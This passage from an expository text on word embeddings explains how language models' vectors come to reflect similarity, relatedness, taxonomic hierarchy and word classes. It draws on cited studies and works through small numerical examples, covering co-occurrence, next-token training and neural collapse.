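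Those stricter instructions came from SimLex-999, a set of 999 pairs that Hill and colleagues built to measure similarity alone. They showed 500 people examples of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", and of pairs that are related but not similar, such as "car" and "tyre". They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind, so most pairs were associated whether or not they were similar. "Smart" and "dumb" are strongly associated but scored only 0.6 out of 10 for similarity.

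The models that Hill and colleagues tested in 2014 had correlations of 0.10 to 0.41 with these ratings, and all of them did worse on the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Grammatical contexts clearly helped. Reducing word2vec's window from ten words to two helped with verbs and adjectives but made almost no difference overall, a smaller effect than Levy and Goldberg's nearest neighbours might suggest.

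The static embeddings of a language model favour similarity more strongly. Other researchers had split WordSim-353 into similar pairs, such as "car" and "truck", and merely related ones, such as "car" and "road". Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared people's ratings of both groups with the static embeddings of Pythia 12B, an openly available language model. The correlation was 0.56 for the similar pairs and 0.21 for the related ones. For GloVe, an older program that works from co-occurrence counts, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. Pythia's embeddings matched people's sense of similarity about as well as GloVe's did, but reflected much less of the thematic relations.

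The best recent scores come from text embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors for search engines. Ranjan (2025), in *One Word Is Not Enough*, found that these models do better on single words when a short prompt such as "meaning:" comes before the word. A Cohere model had the highest correlation on SimLex-999, at 0.69, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for older static embeddings. An OpenAI model had the highest on WordSim-353, at 0.81.

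The model's score of 0.69 doesn't show that it does better than a person, although Hill and colleagues reported only 0.67 for agreement between human raters. Their figure compares one person with another, while the model was compared with the average of many people, which is easier to match. On WordSim-353, human agreement rises from 0.61 to 0.76 when each rater is compared with the average of the others. Ranjan also tried several prompts on the test itself and reported each model's best score. The companies do not disclose how they trained their models, so the improvement may come partly from training on pairs of sentences that people had labelled by meaning, and not only from the distribution of words.

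Asking a language model to rate word pairs separates similarity from relatedness better than measuring the cosine between its vectors, which gives only one number for each pair. In *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026), four language models rated 659 pairs, once for similarity and once for relatedness. Their combined ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.90 for similarity and 0.88 for relatedness.

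People also have associations that do not specify a relation. In experiments on semantic priming, a person sees a string of letters and decides as quickly as possible whether it is a word. People recognise "doctor" faster if they have just read "hospital". *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, 2025) gives an example with words of the same kind. French speakers took an average of 628 milliseconds to recognise "morphine" after "aspirine", and 690 after "conclusion". In a set of static embeddings, the cosine similarity of "morphine" was 0.54 with "aspirine" and 0.08 with "conclusion". Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report that models of this type predict whether priming will occur and how strong it will be.

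Priming is therefore evidence that vague closeness between words isn't peculiar to machines. It doesn't show that closeness is enough for knowledge, because people who respond faster to "doctor" after "hospital" can also explain that a doctor works in a hospital and is not a kind of hospital.

### Why "is a" is the hard case

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that a cat is a kind of animal rather than the reverse. Researchers first looked for this direction in counts of the contexts where each word appears. If "animal" applies to everything "cat" applies to, it should be able to appear in all the same contexts and in others. But speakers usually choose the more specific word. For example, few people would say they were taking their animal to the vet.

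A second approach was to train a classifier on pairs of word vectors, some of them true "is a" pairs. Such classifiers scored well, but Omer Levy, Steffen Remus and colleagues found in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015) that the classifiers had often learned only which words are typical general terms. A classifier trained on many pairs in which "animal" was the correct general term would accept "animal" for almost any word. When they recombined the words of true pairs into false pairs, the classifiers that accepted more of the true pairs also accepted more of the false ones.

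The simplest classifiers can't avoid some errors of this type. They place the two vectors side by side and compute a weighted sum, so the score for a pair is one number for the specific word plus another for the general word. The scores of cat-animal and car-vehicle therefore add up to the same total as those of cat-vehicle and car-animal. If both true pairs are above the cut-off, at least one of the false pairs must be above it too.

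A later detector, described by Shwartz and Dagan (2016) in *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations*, combined word vectors with phrases that link two words, as in "animals such as cats". These phrases indicate the direction of the relation, but only because a writer has more or less stated it.

Language models did not remove the problem at once. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google. A probe for "is a" was right more than 90 percent of the time when the specific word had appeared in its training data, but less than 60 percent, close to guessing, when neither word had. Diera and Scherp's probe did better on new words, recognising 75 percent of the pairs that ran from a specific word to a general one. However, their unrelated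 pairs were random combinations such as "dog" and "table". A harder test would include pairs such as "cat" and "vehicle", where the second word is general but wrong.

Cao and colleagues used a score that can depend on both the match and the order. It places a table of weights, W, between the two vectors:

score(x, y) = xᵀ W y

This multiplies every entry of x by every entry of y, weights each product by an entry of W, and adds up the results. With the invented vectors cat (5, 1) and animal (4, 2), suppose W gives a weight of 1 to the first entry of x times the second entry of y, -1 to the second entry of x times the first entry of y, and 0 to the rest. Then cat-animal scores 5 × 2 - 1 × 4 = 6 and animal-cat scores -6, so the direction is now correct. But "doctor" is (1, 5), so cat-doctor scores 24, which wrongly ranks "a cat is a doctor" above "a cat is an animal". It is easy to make a score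 asymmetric, but the weights must also give correct answers for thousands of other pairs.

The researchers fitted such weights for six relations, using the internal vectors of several kinds of language model. They trained only on direct links, such as cat to feline and feline to carnivore. Earlier studies had also trained their probes on indirect links, such as cat to carnivore, so those probes could have learned from examples that "is a" carries over from one step to the next. With the stricter training, the vectors reflected the direction of "is a" and similar relations only moderately well, and the two-way nature of synonyms and opposites even less well. Cao and colleagues regard this as possible evidence against the view that distribution alone can teach the senses of words. The evidence is limited, because the vectors may still contain a relation in a form that this type of score fails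 to recover.

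## How a taxonomy appears in the vectors without being written down

Cao and colleagues looked for the "is a" relation one pair at a time. These relations also form a tree, with cats under mammals and mammals under animals, and the tree can affect the arrangement of many vectors even when the relation is hard to detect in single pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, found such an arrangement in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In their account, the vector for a narrower class is the vector for the broader class plus a refinement at right angles to it.

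They explained the arrangement by what the vectors must do when the model chooses a word. Two years later, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart derived much the same arrangement from counts of neighbouring words. If those counts are enough to produce the tree in the vectors, the tree is weaker evidence of a stored taxonomy than it first appears.

### A parent plus a refinement

The vectors in this account represent classes rather than single words. Park and colleagues took all the tokens that name animals, such as "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and looked for one vector that represents being an animal. They defined it by how predictions change when it is added to h, the contextual vector whose dot products with the unembeddings are the tokens' scores. Adding it should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal word and another. A vector that also favoured mammals over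 birds would mix "animal" with "mammal".

This requirement means that adding the animal vector to h must raise the scores of "cat" and "dog" by exactly the same amount, so all animal words have the same dot product with the animal vector. The difference between the mammal and bird vectors is therefore at right angles to the animal vector. In an invented example with two dimensions, let animal be (2, 0), mammal (2, 1) and bird (2, -1). Adding (2, 0) to h raises the scores of words at (2, 1) and (2, -1) by 4 each. The difference between mammal and animal is (0, 1), and its dot product with (2, 0) is zero. Mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because they share the animal part.

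The right angles appear only after a change of coordinates called whitening. Whitening subtracts the average unembedding from each token's unembedding, then rescales the results so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance across the vocabulary. A matching change to h keeps the model's probabilities the same.

Park and colleagues tested the account on 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each class's vector from 70 percent of its words and checked it on the other 30 percent. For the nouns, the unseen words' dot products with the class vector were close to the predicted value, and those of random words were close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the unseen words' dot products also dropped to about zero.

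They also added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to h. On average, this raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by only -0.06 on average, although the change varied by about 1.2 from pair to pair. The dot products determine these changes regardless of the text, so the experiment tests only the last step of the model's computation, where it scores the candidates.

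*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports the same arrangement for languages. The vectors for individual Germanic languages form the corners of a figure roughly perpendicular to a direction for the Germanic family.

### Right angles are common

In a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's, even random vectors are nearly at right angles. Two random vectors with 2,048 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02, and a right angle has a cosine of zero. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong forum post, reports the results of running Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense classes, each a long list of unrelated objects. The nonsense classes produced the same right angles, and so did animal classes with random, untrained unembeddings. Words for joy came out unrelated to sadness, though one would expect them to be opposed to it.

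The post explains this with six made-up tokens, a to f. Suppose whitening has put their vectors at right angles, each with length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". With the lengths that Park and colleagues prescribe, the blegg vector is the average of a, b and c, and the lant vector is a. The blegg vector's dot products with a and with itself are both 1/3, so the vector from blegg to lant is at right angles to blegg. The classes have no meaning, so the result comes from one word list containing the other.

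Park and colleagues had run controls that answer part of this objection. In one, they replaced each class's parent with a random class. Subtracting an unrelated vector from the mammal vector gives a difference that can't be at right angles to the subtracted vector, because it contains a negative copy of that vector. If the two original vectors have equal length and a cosine of zero, the difference has a cosine of -0.71 with the subtracted vector. The real parents gave cosines near zero, as the theory predicts. But nested word lists alone can produce this result, and the shuffled unembeddings passed the same test.

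The researchers therefore drew a separate 70 percent of the words for each class, so about 30 percent of the words used for the mammal vector were not used for the animal vector. The cosine stayed near zero with the real unembeddings but moved to about -0.2 with shuffled ones, much further from zero than chance would produce in 2,048 dimensions. Sibling classes such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors only with the real unembeddings.

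I think the objection doesn't affect a smaller finding. Animal words share a common component, so a sample of them is a good guide to the others, and the same holds for hundreds of classes at different levels. This finding doesn't depend on the explanation by function, since we would expect words that appear in similar contexts to share a component anyway.

### From distance in the tree to co-occurrence

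Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from the assumption that words closer together in WordNet's tree occur near each other more often in text. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "bird" is one link from "animal" and two from "fish", by way of "animal".

They checked the assumption on English Wikipedia, counting nouns within 16 places of each other and giving nearer neighbours more weight. As the measure of co-occurrence they used M*, the table that Karkada and colleagues had derived for word2vec, in which zero means the level of chance. The average entry fell steadily with distance, and this curve fitted it well:

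f(d) = 1.967 × exp(-1.235 × d)

Each extra link multiplies the value by 0.29. The definition of M* makes it possible to convert these values into approximate rates of co-occurrence:

| Links apart | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | about 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
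| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The curve describes averages, and many word pairs fall far from it. For example, "doctor" and "hospital" are thematically related but far apart in the tree. Nava and Wyart treat these deviations as noise. Their theory requires the effect of distance to be strong enough to detect despite the noise when many words are taken together.

### Seven organisms

Their example is a tree of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Filling a seven-by-seven table with f(d) for each pair of words gives an idealised M*, whose eigenvectors supply the dimensions of the word vectors. Multiplying the table by an eigenvector scales every number in that eigenvector by the same factor, called the eigenvalue.

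The contrast between flower and tree is the easiest to check. It assigns 1 to "flower", -1 to "tree" and 0 to every other word. Each word's new number is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the number for that column. The two contributions cancel for "bird", which is four links from both "flower" and "tree", and for "plant", which is one link from each. "Flower" gets f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80, and "tree" gets -1.80. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 1.80, which is the eigenvalue. The contrast between bird and fish works the same way and has the same eigenvalue.

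The contrast between plants and animals gives positive numbers to "plant", "flower" and "tree" and the matching negative numbers to "animal", "bird" and "fish". "Organism" is equally far from both sides and stays at 0. If only "plant" and "animal" were included, the factor would again be 1.80. But "flower" and "tree" are one link from "plant" and three links from "animal", so they reinforce the contrast. The pattern settles at 0.45 for "plant" and 0.39 for "flower" and "tree", with an eigenvalue of 2.71. The broad contrast is stronger than the narrow ones because more words contribute to it.

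The strongest pattern of all is positive for every word and depends only on depth in the tree. It has an eigenvalue of 3.47 and gives 0.48 to "organism", 0.47 to "plant" and "animal", and 0.28 to each of the four words at the bottom. Scaling each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue, as before, gives the first four dimensions:

| | Depth | Plant or animal | Flower or tree | Bird or fish |
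|---|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plant | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 0.88 | -0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| flower | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0 |
| tree | 0.53 | 0.64 | -0.95 | 0 |
| bird | 0.53 | -0.64 | 0 | 0.95 |
| fish | 0.53 | -0.64 | 0 | -0.95 |

With only two numbers per word, "flower" and "tree" would have identical vectors, and each would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with "plant" and -0.18 with "bird". The next two dimensions separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Three weaker patterns, with eigenvalues of 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, account for the rest of the table and mostly adjust how the levels of the taxonomy relate to one another.

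The entries record only how often words appear together, and nobody wrote "a bird is an animal" in this calculation. The branches of the taxonomy appear as positive and negative signs.

### Why broad branches come first

Nava and Wyart proved that the same order holds for any tree in which every class divides into two and all the branches have the same length, provided that f is positive and falls with every extra link. The strongest pattern then has the same sign for all words. Each of the others can be chosen so that it either depends on depth alone or contrasts the two halves of a single branch. The strongest contrast at a higher branching point is at least as strong as the strongest contrast at a lower one.

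The proof generalises the example of plants and animals. For each branching point, a small symmetric matrix describes how the levels below it combine into a contrast. The matrix for a taller branch contains the matrix for a shorter one in its upper left corner, plus rows and columns for the additional levels, so its largest eigenvalue is at least as large. A related result holds for trees that always divide into three or more branches. The theorem applies only approximately to WordNet, whose tree is irregular, with some classes dividing into two and others into dozens.

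An earlier theory of how children learn describes a similar order. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) analyses a simple network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to produce its properties, such as being able to fly. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the contrast between animals and plants is stronger than the contrast between the canary and the salmon, because it accounts for more of the properties. The time the network needs to learn a contrast is roughly inversely proportional to the contrast's strength. The network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees, which resembles the order in which young children learn to distinguish living things.

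Partway through training, the network predicts for a while that salmon can fly, because it has learned to group the salmon with the canary but not yet to distinguish them. The researchers compared this with children's belief that worms have bones, which no child could have learned from experience. A network without a middle layer learns all the contrasts at about the same time, so it never goes through this stage.

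In that theory the network is given the properties of each item, so the tree comes from facts about living things. Nava and Wyart needed only information about which words occur together. Their result also concerns the strength of the patterns rather than the order in which they are learned, although stronger patterns tend to be learned earlier, as Karkada and colleagues had shown for a model close to word2vec. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) tested the order of learning in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It used an artificial language whose word classes are nested inside four broad ones, and found that the models generalise from the most abstract patterns first.

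Broad classes need not give the strongest contrast, however. People name and recognise things most readily at a middle level, for example as birds rather than as animals or robins. Saxe and colleagues showed that the middle level can give the strongest contrast if items in different classes at that level are less alike than chance would predict. Nava and Wyart's theory excludes this case because its f is always positive.

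### Real words and Gemma's unembeddings

Nava and Wyart chose the words in the seven-word example to make the pattern easy to see. For their main test, they drew trees from WordNet at random. Each tree had three levels below the starting word, with two branches at every point, for a total of 15 words. Only 21 starting words had enough suitable words below them, and they drew up to 5,000 trees from each.

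To find suitable words, the researchers had to simplify WordNet. They kept single words that were also single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Where an entry had several parents, they kept one, and they gave each word only one place in the tree. For each entry they chose the word most often used in that sense, and dropped the entry if no word was clearly the best. This left 11,735 words. The "word2vec" vectors in the test came directly from the eigenvectors of M*, without training.

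For each tree, the researchers compared the strongest patterns in the real vectors with those that the curve f predicted. "Flower or tree" and "bird or fish" are equally strong in theory, so a little noise can mix them into two other patterns that carry the same information. The researchers therefore compared the strongest k patterns on each side as a group, rather than one by one, and measured how far the two groups overlapped. The score is 1 if the groups span the same space and averages k/15 for a random choice.

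Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the theory better than a control in which the researchers shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. They also did better than a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors but reassigned them to different places in the tree. Any 15 related words might share some structure, so the stricter comparison shows that each word's position in the tree matters. The result also held when the researchers replaced the exponential curve with a power law. With seven-word trees, 144 starting words qualified, and most of them did better than the stricter control.

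When Nava and Wyart gave Gemma or Llama 3.2 1B a single word and took the contextual embedding from the middle layer, they could still detect the tree, but much more weakly than in the unembeddings. A middle layer also computes other things, and a single word gives the model little context, so this test provides little evidence about how models represent the tree when they read ordinary text.

The last test bears most directly on Park and colleagues' work. Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors from the curve f alone, then estimated class vectors by Park and colleagues' method, including the separate 70 percent samples. The step from parent to child was again close to a right angle with the parent, but clearly not when they substituted the wrong parent or shuffled the vectors. The angles varied more than in Gemma and were not exactly right angles, even though these vectors contained no noise.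 So a table that records only distance in a tree approximately reproduces, on average, the main evidence for the functional account.

### What the tree in the vectors is evidence for

Nava and Wyart conclude that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The first half is fair, but the second goes beyond their evidence. They showed that co-occurrence is sufficient to produce the pattern in a model like word2vec, but they did not follow a transformer through training, which they list as an open problem. Showing that one cause is sufficient does not rule out another, and a pattern that starts as a by-product of the text can later be used by other layers.

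The two explanations may be compatible. Training favours good predictions, so it favours an animal vector of the kind Park and colleagues describe only if that vector helps predict the text. It helps when many passages make an animal word likely without favouring mammals over birds. Such passages also contribute to the co-occurrence counts. On this reading, the functional account describes how the vectors can affect predictions, and the statistical account describes why training on real text would produce them.

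Either way, the tree was in the text before it was in the model, as the calendar was. *Context Staircase* (2026) makes a similar point about next-token statistics, which are closer to what language models learn from. Tabulating these statistics for the seven weekdays in a corpus of 36 billion tokens arranges the days in a cycle before any model is trained. Finding the tree in a model's vectors therefore shows that training preserved a structure that counting could also have found, but doesn't by itself show that the model has worked out a taxonomy.

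This structure also doesn't capture which of two words in the taxonomy is more general, because distance in the tree, like cosine similarity, is the same in both directions. In the chain bird, animal, organism, the three distances are 1, 1 and 2, and turning the chain upside down doesn't change them. The "depth" column in the seven-word table measures how central a word is among those chosen, so it isn't a reliable guide to generality, even though it ranks "organism" above "bird". In a 15-word tree with the same curve, the word at the top scores lower than the two words directly below it.

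Evidence from mathematics fits this closely. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied 101 mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, which include one another by definition: every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field. For each structure, Gangloff had a language model write texts about it, recorded the internal states of other models at the end of each text, and averaged these states into one vector. The vectors reflected how far apart two structures were in the graph of inclusions but not which one included the other. Counts of individual words in the same texts reflected the distances at least as well. Once Gangloff removed what the counts could explain, the vectors no longer reflected the distances. Park and colleagues' right angles did not appear among these structures, whose names often contain several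 tokens.

The models contained more information than these averages. Gangloff successfully trained a probe on their internal activations to detect whether a given object was an instance of a given structure. The same probe failed on word counts, which ignore word order and so can't distinguish "every field is a ring" from "every ring is a field". This is a good reason not to treat the tree in the static vectors as all that a model has learned about classes. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, also recovered parents from the contextual embeddings of their children, and could often change which parent the model predicted by altering those embeddings.

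Ambiguous words are another reason to look beyond static vectors. Nava and Wyart left them out because a word with two meanings, such as "bank", belongs in two places in the tree, but a static vector can occupy only one.

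## What learning to predict the next token does to the clusters

Most of the explanations so far concern word2vec and similar models, which learn from pairs of nearby words. A language model learns to predict the next token from all the text before it, so its clusters depend on which tokens can follow the same texts. Training also arranges a second set of vectors, one for every stretch of text the model processes.

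### Two contexts and three tokens

As before, a token's score is h · u, the dot product of the contextual vector h for the text so far and the token's unembedding u. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "cat", "dog" and "plate", and the training text has only two contexts, "she fed the" and "the vet examined the". After each context, the next token is "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, and never "plate". An untrained model gives each token a probability of about 1/3.

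Calculus gives the direction in which a small training step moves an unembedding. For each context, the change is:

change in u = step size × (actual share - predicted probability) × h

The difference in brackets is 1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6 for "cat" and "dog", and 0 - 1/3 = -1/3 for "plate". Both contexts therefore push "cat" and "dog" equally in the same direction, and push "plate" twice as hard in the opposite direction. If "cat" starts with a higher score than "dog", its predicted probability is higher and its push is smaller, so the score for "dog" catches up.

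A similar rule applies to the contexts. The change in h is the sum of all the unembeddings, each multiplied by its token's difference in brackets and by the step size. These differences are the same for both contexts, so both move towards "cat" and "dog" and away from "plate". Contexts with the same likely continuations end up close together, whatever words they contain. (In a real model h is the output of the layers, so training can move it only by changing weights that also affect other contexts.)

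Tokens can become similar by sharing only some contexts. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) uses the phrases "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups" as an example. "Three" and "four" become similar because "teams" follows both, and "teams" and "groups" become similar because both follow "four". A model can then give "three groups" a reasonable probability even if the phrase never occurs in its training text.

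Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, turned this tendency into a theorem. Each token has a distribution over the contexts in which it occurs, and the Hellinger distance measures how much two such distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. Wang proved that, under certain conditions, the distance between two unembeddings rises and falls with this measure, within a margin of:

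√(prediction error / frequency of the rarer token)

The prediction error is the average divergence between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If the predictions are perfect, two tokens with the same distribution over contexts get the same vector. But the guarantee becomes trivial when the margin reaches 1, because the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1. For a word that makes up one token in 20,000, the prediction error would have to be below 0.00005 to keep the margin below 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why clusters form than for guaranteeing that any particular cluster will.

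The scoring rule also doesn't fix the coordinates. Multiplying the first entry of every unembedding by ten and dividing the first entry of every h by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Yet it raises the cosine similarity of the invented vectors cat (5, 1) and doctor (1, 5) from 0.38 to 0.90. Identical vectors stay identical under any such change, but the training objective alone doesn't determine how similar the others are.

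### Reading a token and predicting it

The rule for u acts directly on the unembeddings. Static embeddings can form clusters for a different reason. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, wanted a network to react similarly to synonyms in its input, which calls for similar static embeddings. They also wanted it to give similar scores to interchangeable words in its output, which calls for similar unembeddings.

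Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use one table for both input and output. Others, such as Llama 3 and the larger Qwen3 models, use separate tables. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OLMo-1B with shared and separate tables. After they fitted the best linear map between the tables, the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output table and 0.53 with the separate input table. Prediction errors reach the output side directly, and updates from that side dominate the changes to a shared table early in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal from the input side, the shared table's bias toward the output side shrank. The clusters in a shared table are therefore mainly groups of tokens that can fill the same gap in a text.

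How far ahead a model predicts also affects its clusters. In *Word Class Representations Spontaneously Emerge from Successor Representations Trained on Natural Language*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2026) trained a network to take a single word and predict a weighted mixture of the words that follow it. The next word made up 80 percent of the mixture at the shortest horizon and 20 percent at the longest. Clusters matched parts of speech best at the shortest horizon. The researchers suggest that longer horizons shift the grouping towards broader context and meaning, much as a wider window does in word2vec.

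They describe the word classes as emerging without supervision, but they had replaced rare words in the training text with tags such as "UNK_NOUN" and "UNK_VERB". The network was therefore learning to predict some parts of speech directly, which may have improved the match.

### A table of what can follow what

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended this reasoning to a whole vocabulary. They began with a table with a row for every token and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then centred the table by subtracting each column's average from its entries.

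The scoring rule explains why the table leaves out how often a token follows a context. If "cat" follows a context twice as often as "dog", the correct difference between their scores is log 2, or 0.69, and training can settle there. A token that never follows the context should have a probability of zero, which no finite score can produce, so training keeps lowering its score relative to the others. After enough training, the score gap between possible and impossible tokens outweighs every other difference.

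Zhao and Thrampoulidis illustrated their account with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Here is a smaller invented table of the same type, after centring:

| | has eyes | uses sunlight for food | stays warm-blooded | lives in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | -0.50 | 0.75 | -0.25 |
| trout | 0.50 | -0.50 | -0.25 | 0.75 |
| apple | -0.50 | 0.50 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
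| tulip | -0.50 | 0.50 | -0.25 | -0.25 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into patterns, as eigenvectors did for tables of words by words. Each pattern has one number for every token, one number for every context, and a singular value that measures its strength. These sets of numbers are the singular vectors. This table has only two patterns:

| | dog | trout | apple | tulip | singular value |
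|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first pattern | 0.50 | 0.50 | -0.50 | -0.50 | 1.58 |
| second pattern | 0.71 | -0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first pattern contrasts animals with plants, and the second contrasts the dog with the trout. No pattern separates "apple" from "tulip", because they follow exactly the same contexts and so have identical vectors.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis call each pattern a concept. Tokens and contexts both get coordinates from these concepts, as words did from eigenvectors, so they share one space. As in Saxe and colleagues' theory, stronger patterns take less time to learn. Learning to separate animals from plants would take about 63 percent as long as learning to separate dog from trout. Zhao and Thrampoulidis derived this for a simpler measure of error than language models use, but a two-layer transformer trained in the usual way learned in the same order. It could tell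 animals from plants after 20 passes through its data, and learned finer distinctions, such as which organisms live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

On this account, a cluster is defined by a combination of signs, one for each concept. "Dog" and "trout" are both positive on the first concept, which makes them animals, but they have opposite signs on the second. Five concepts allow 32 combinations, and seven allow 128. The larger a token's numbers are in absolute value, the more typical it is of its cluster.

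The researchers tested this on two small collections of real text, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts. Single concepts from these texts, unlike the contrast between animals and plants, often had no meaning that a person could recognise. Combinations of five to seven signs did pick out recognisable groups: past-tense verbs and proper names in simple children's stories, and months, numbers and units in Wikipedia articles. These combinations also matched contexts with the words that follow them. Contexts such as "want to" and "have to" had the same signs as infinitive verbs, and those ending in "was so" or "was very" had the same signs as adjectives.

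These clusters have a definite border where the sign changes, but the scoring rule doesn't treat that border as a standard of membership. A token's scores change smoothly as its vector crosses zero. The researchers also chose how many concepts to combine, and judged the results by looking at the most typical words. Only some of the combinations formed groups that made sense.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis extracted GPT-2's patterns from its unembeddings because the full table would have been too large to build. Combining signs again produced groups with recognisable meanings. This shows that the method works on the vectors of a real model, but not that GPT-2's patterns came from a table of possible continuations. The theory also assumes that the model has at least as many dimensions as tokens and trains long enough for the gaps between possible and impossible tokens to dominate. Language models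 usually have far fewer dimensions. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect such models to learn only the strongest concepts, and a small experiment with artificial data supported this.

### Contexts that never repeat

In both worked examples, some contexts have several possible continuations. That is realistic for contexts of a few words, but longer sequences are less likely to repeat. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that in a test set of Wikipedia text, 6 percent of two-word sequences and 31 percent of three-word sequences did not occur in the training set. A context of a thousand tokens will almost never occur twice unless somebody has copied it. If the table used contexts that long, nearly every column would contain a single 1.

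If each token also came next equally often, every pattern would have the same singular value, so no contrast would be stronger than another. Researchers have studied this situation in image classifiers, where it is called neural collapse. Given enough training, all inputs with the same correct answer get the same vector, and the vectors for different answers are all equally far apart. A language model in that state would group contexts only by the exact next token, so contexts followed by "cat" would be no closer to those followed by "dog" than to those followed by "plate".

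Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied why language models still learn meaningful groupings. They trained small transformers on an artificial language of colours and shapes. Each of its 800 inputs has three tokens: a unique identification number, a shade such as "dark red", and a shape such as "small circle". The model predicts one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE, each combining one of two colours with one of four shapes. Each colour and shape has three variants, and the model never receives "red" or "circle" as a separate token. Nothing in the labels themselves shows that RED_CIRCLE has more in common with RED_SQUARE than with BLUE_STAR.

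The researchers compared the similarities among the models' final vectors with two predictions. One counts shared attributes, so two red circles score 2, a red circle and a red square score 1, and a red circle and a blue star score 0. The other, from neural collapse, depends only on whether two inputs have the same label. Early in training, the similarities followed the number of shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. Over 10,000 passes, this correlation fell and the match with neural collapse increased. The correlation rose and fell most in the largest models, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early grouping. It still rose and fell when the researchers left out all pairs of inputs with the same label.

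The early grouping comes from overlap between the inputs. No whole input repeats, but "dark red" occurs in many of them, so a training step on one affects the vectors of the others. The researchers worked out the first step for a simpler model that adds up a vector for each feature of the input and scales the result to a fixed length. With 100 inputs per label, the step moves a red circle's vector towards RED_CIRCLE with a weight of 201, towards each label that shares one attribute with a weight of 100, and towards the rest with a weight of 0. The vectors for red circles and red squares therefore start moving in partly the same direction.

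Later in training, the model can reduce its remaining errors only by separating every label equally from all the others. The identification numbers make this possible, because training can adjust the vector for one number without affecting any other input.

This answers part of the puzzle, since natural contexts also share words and phrases even when they never repeat as a whole. But the artificial language makes the task easier. Its inputs are unique only because of a number that carries no information, and if a model ignores that number, the same shades and shapes repeatedly lead to the same labels. In natural text, the words that make a context unique can also change what comes next.

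The later loss of the grouping may not carry over to full-size models. These usually train on most of their text about once, not 10,000 times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with so little repetition. Short contexts, such as the first few tokens of a document, repeat with different continuations, but they make up a tiny share of the training data. Equal separation also needs nearly as many dimensions as there are different answers. That was easy with eight labels and up to 64 dimensions, but it is impossible with 256,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions.

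Still, the tendency isn't confined to artificial languages. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports that, across hundreds of language models, signs of neural collapse grew stronger with more size and training, and were associated with better performance on new text. Gemma's unembeddings still have clear clusters, so any collapse in that model is far from complete.

Even in the artificial languages, the grouping faded unevenly. When the correct label depended on a nested grammar, traces of the grouping remained visible after 10,000 passes, most clearly in the narrowest models. In the colour and shape language, some earlier layers still grouped inputs by attribute after the last layer had moved towards grouping them by label.

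### From a static vector to a vector in context

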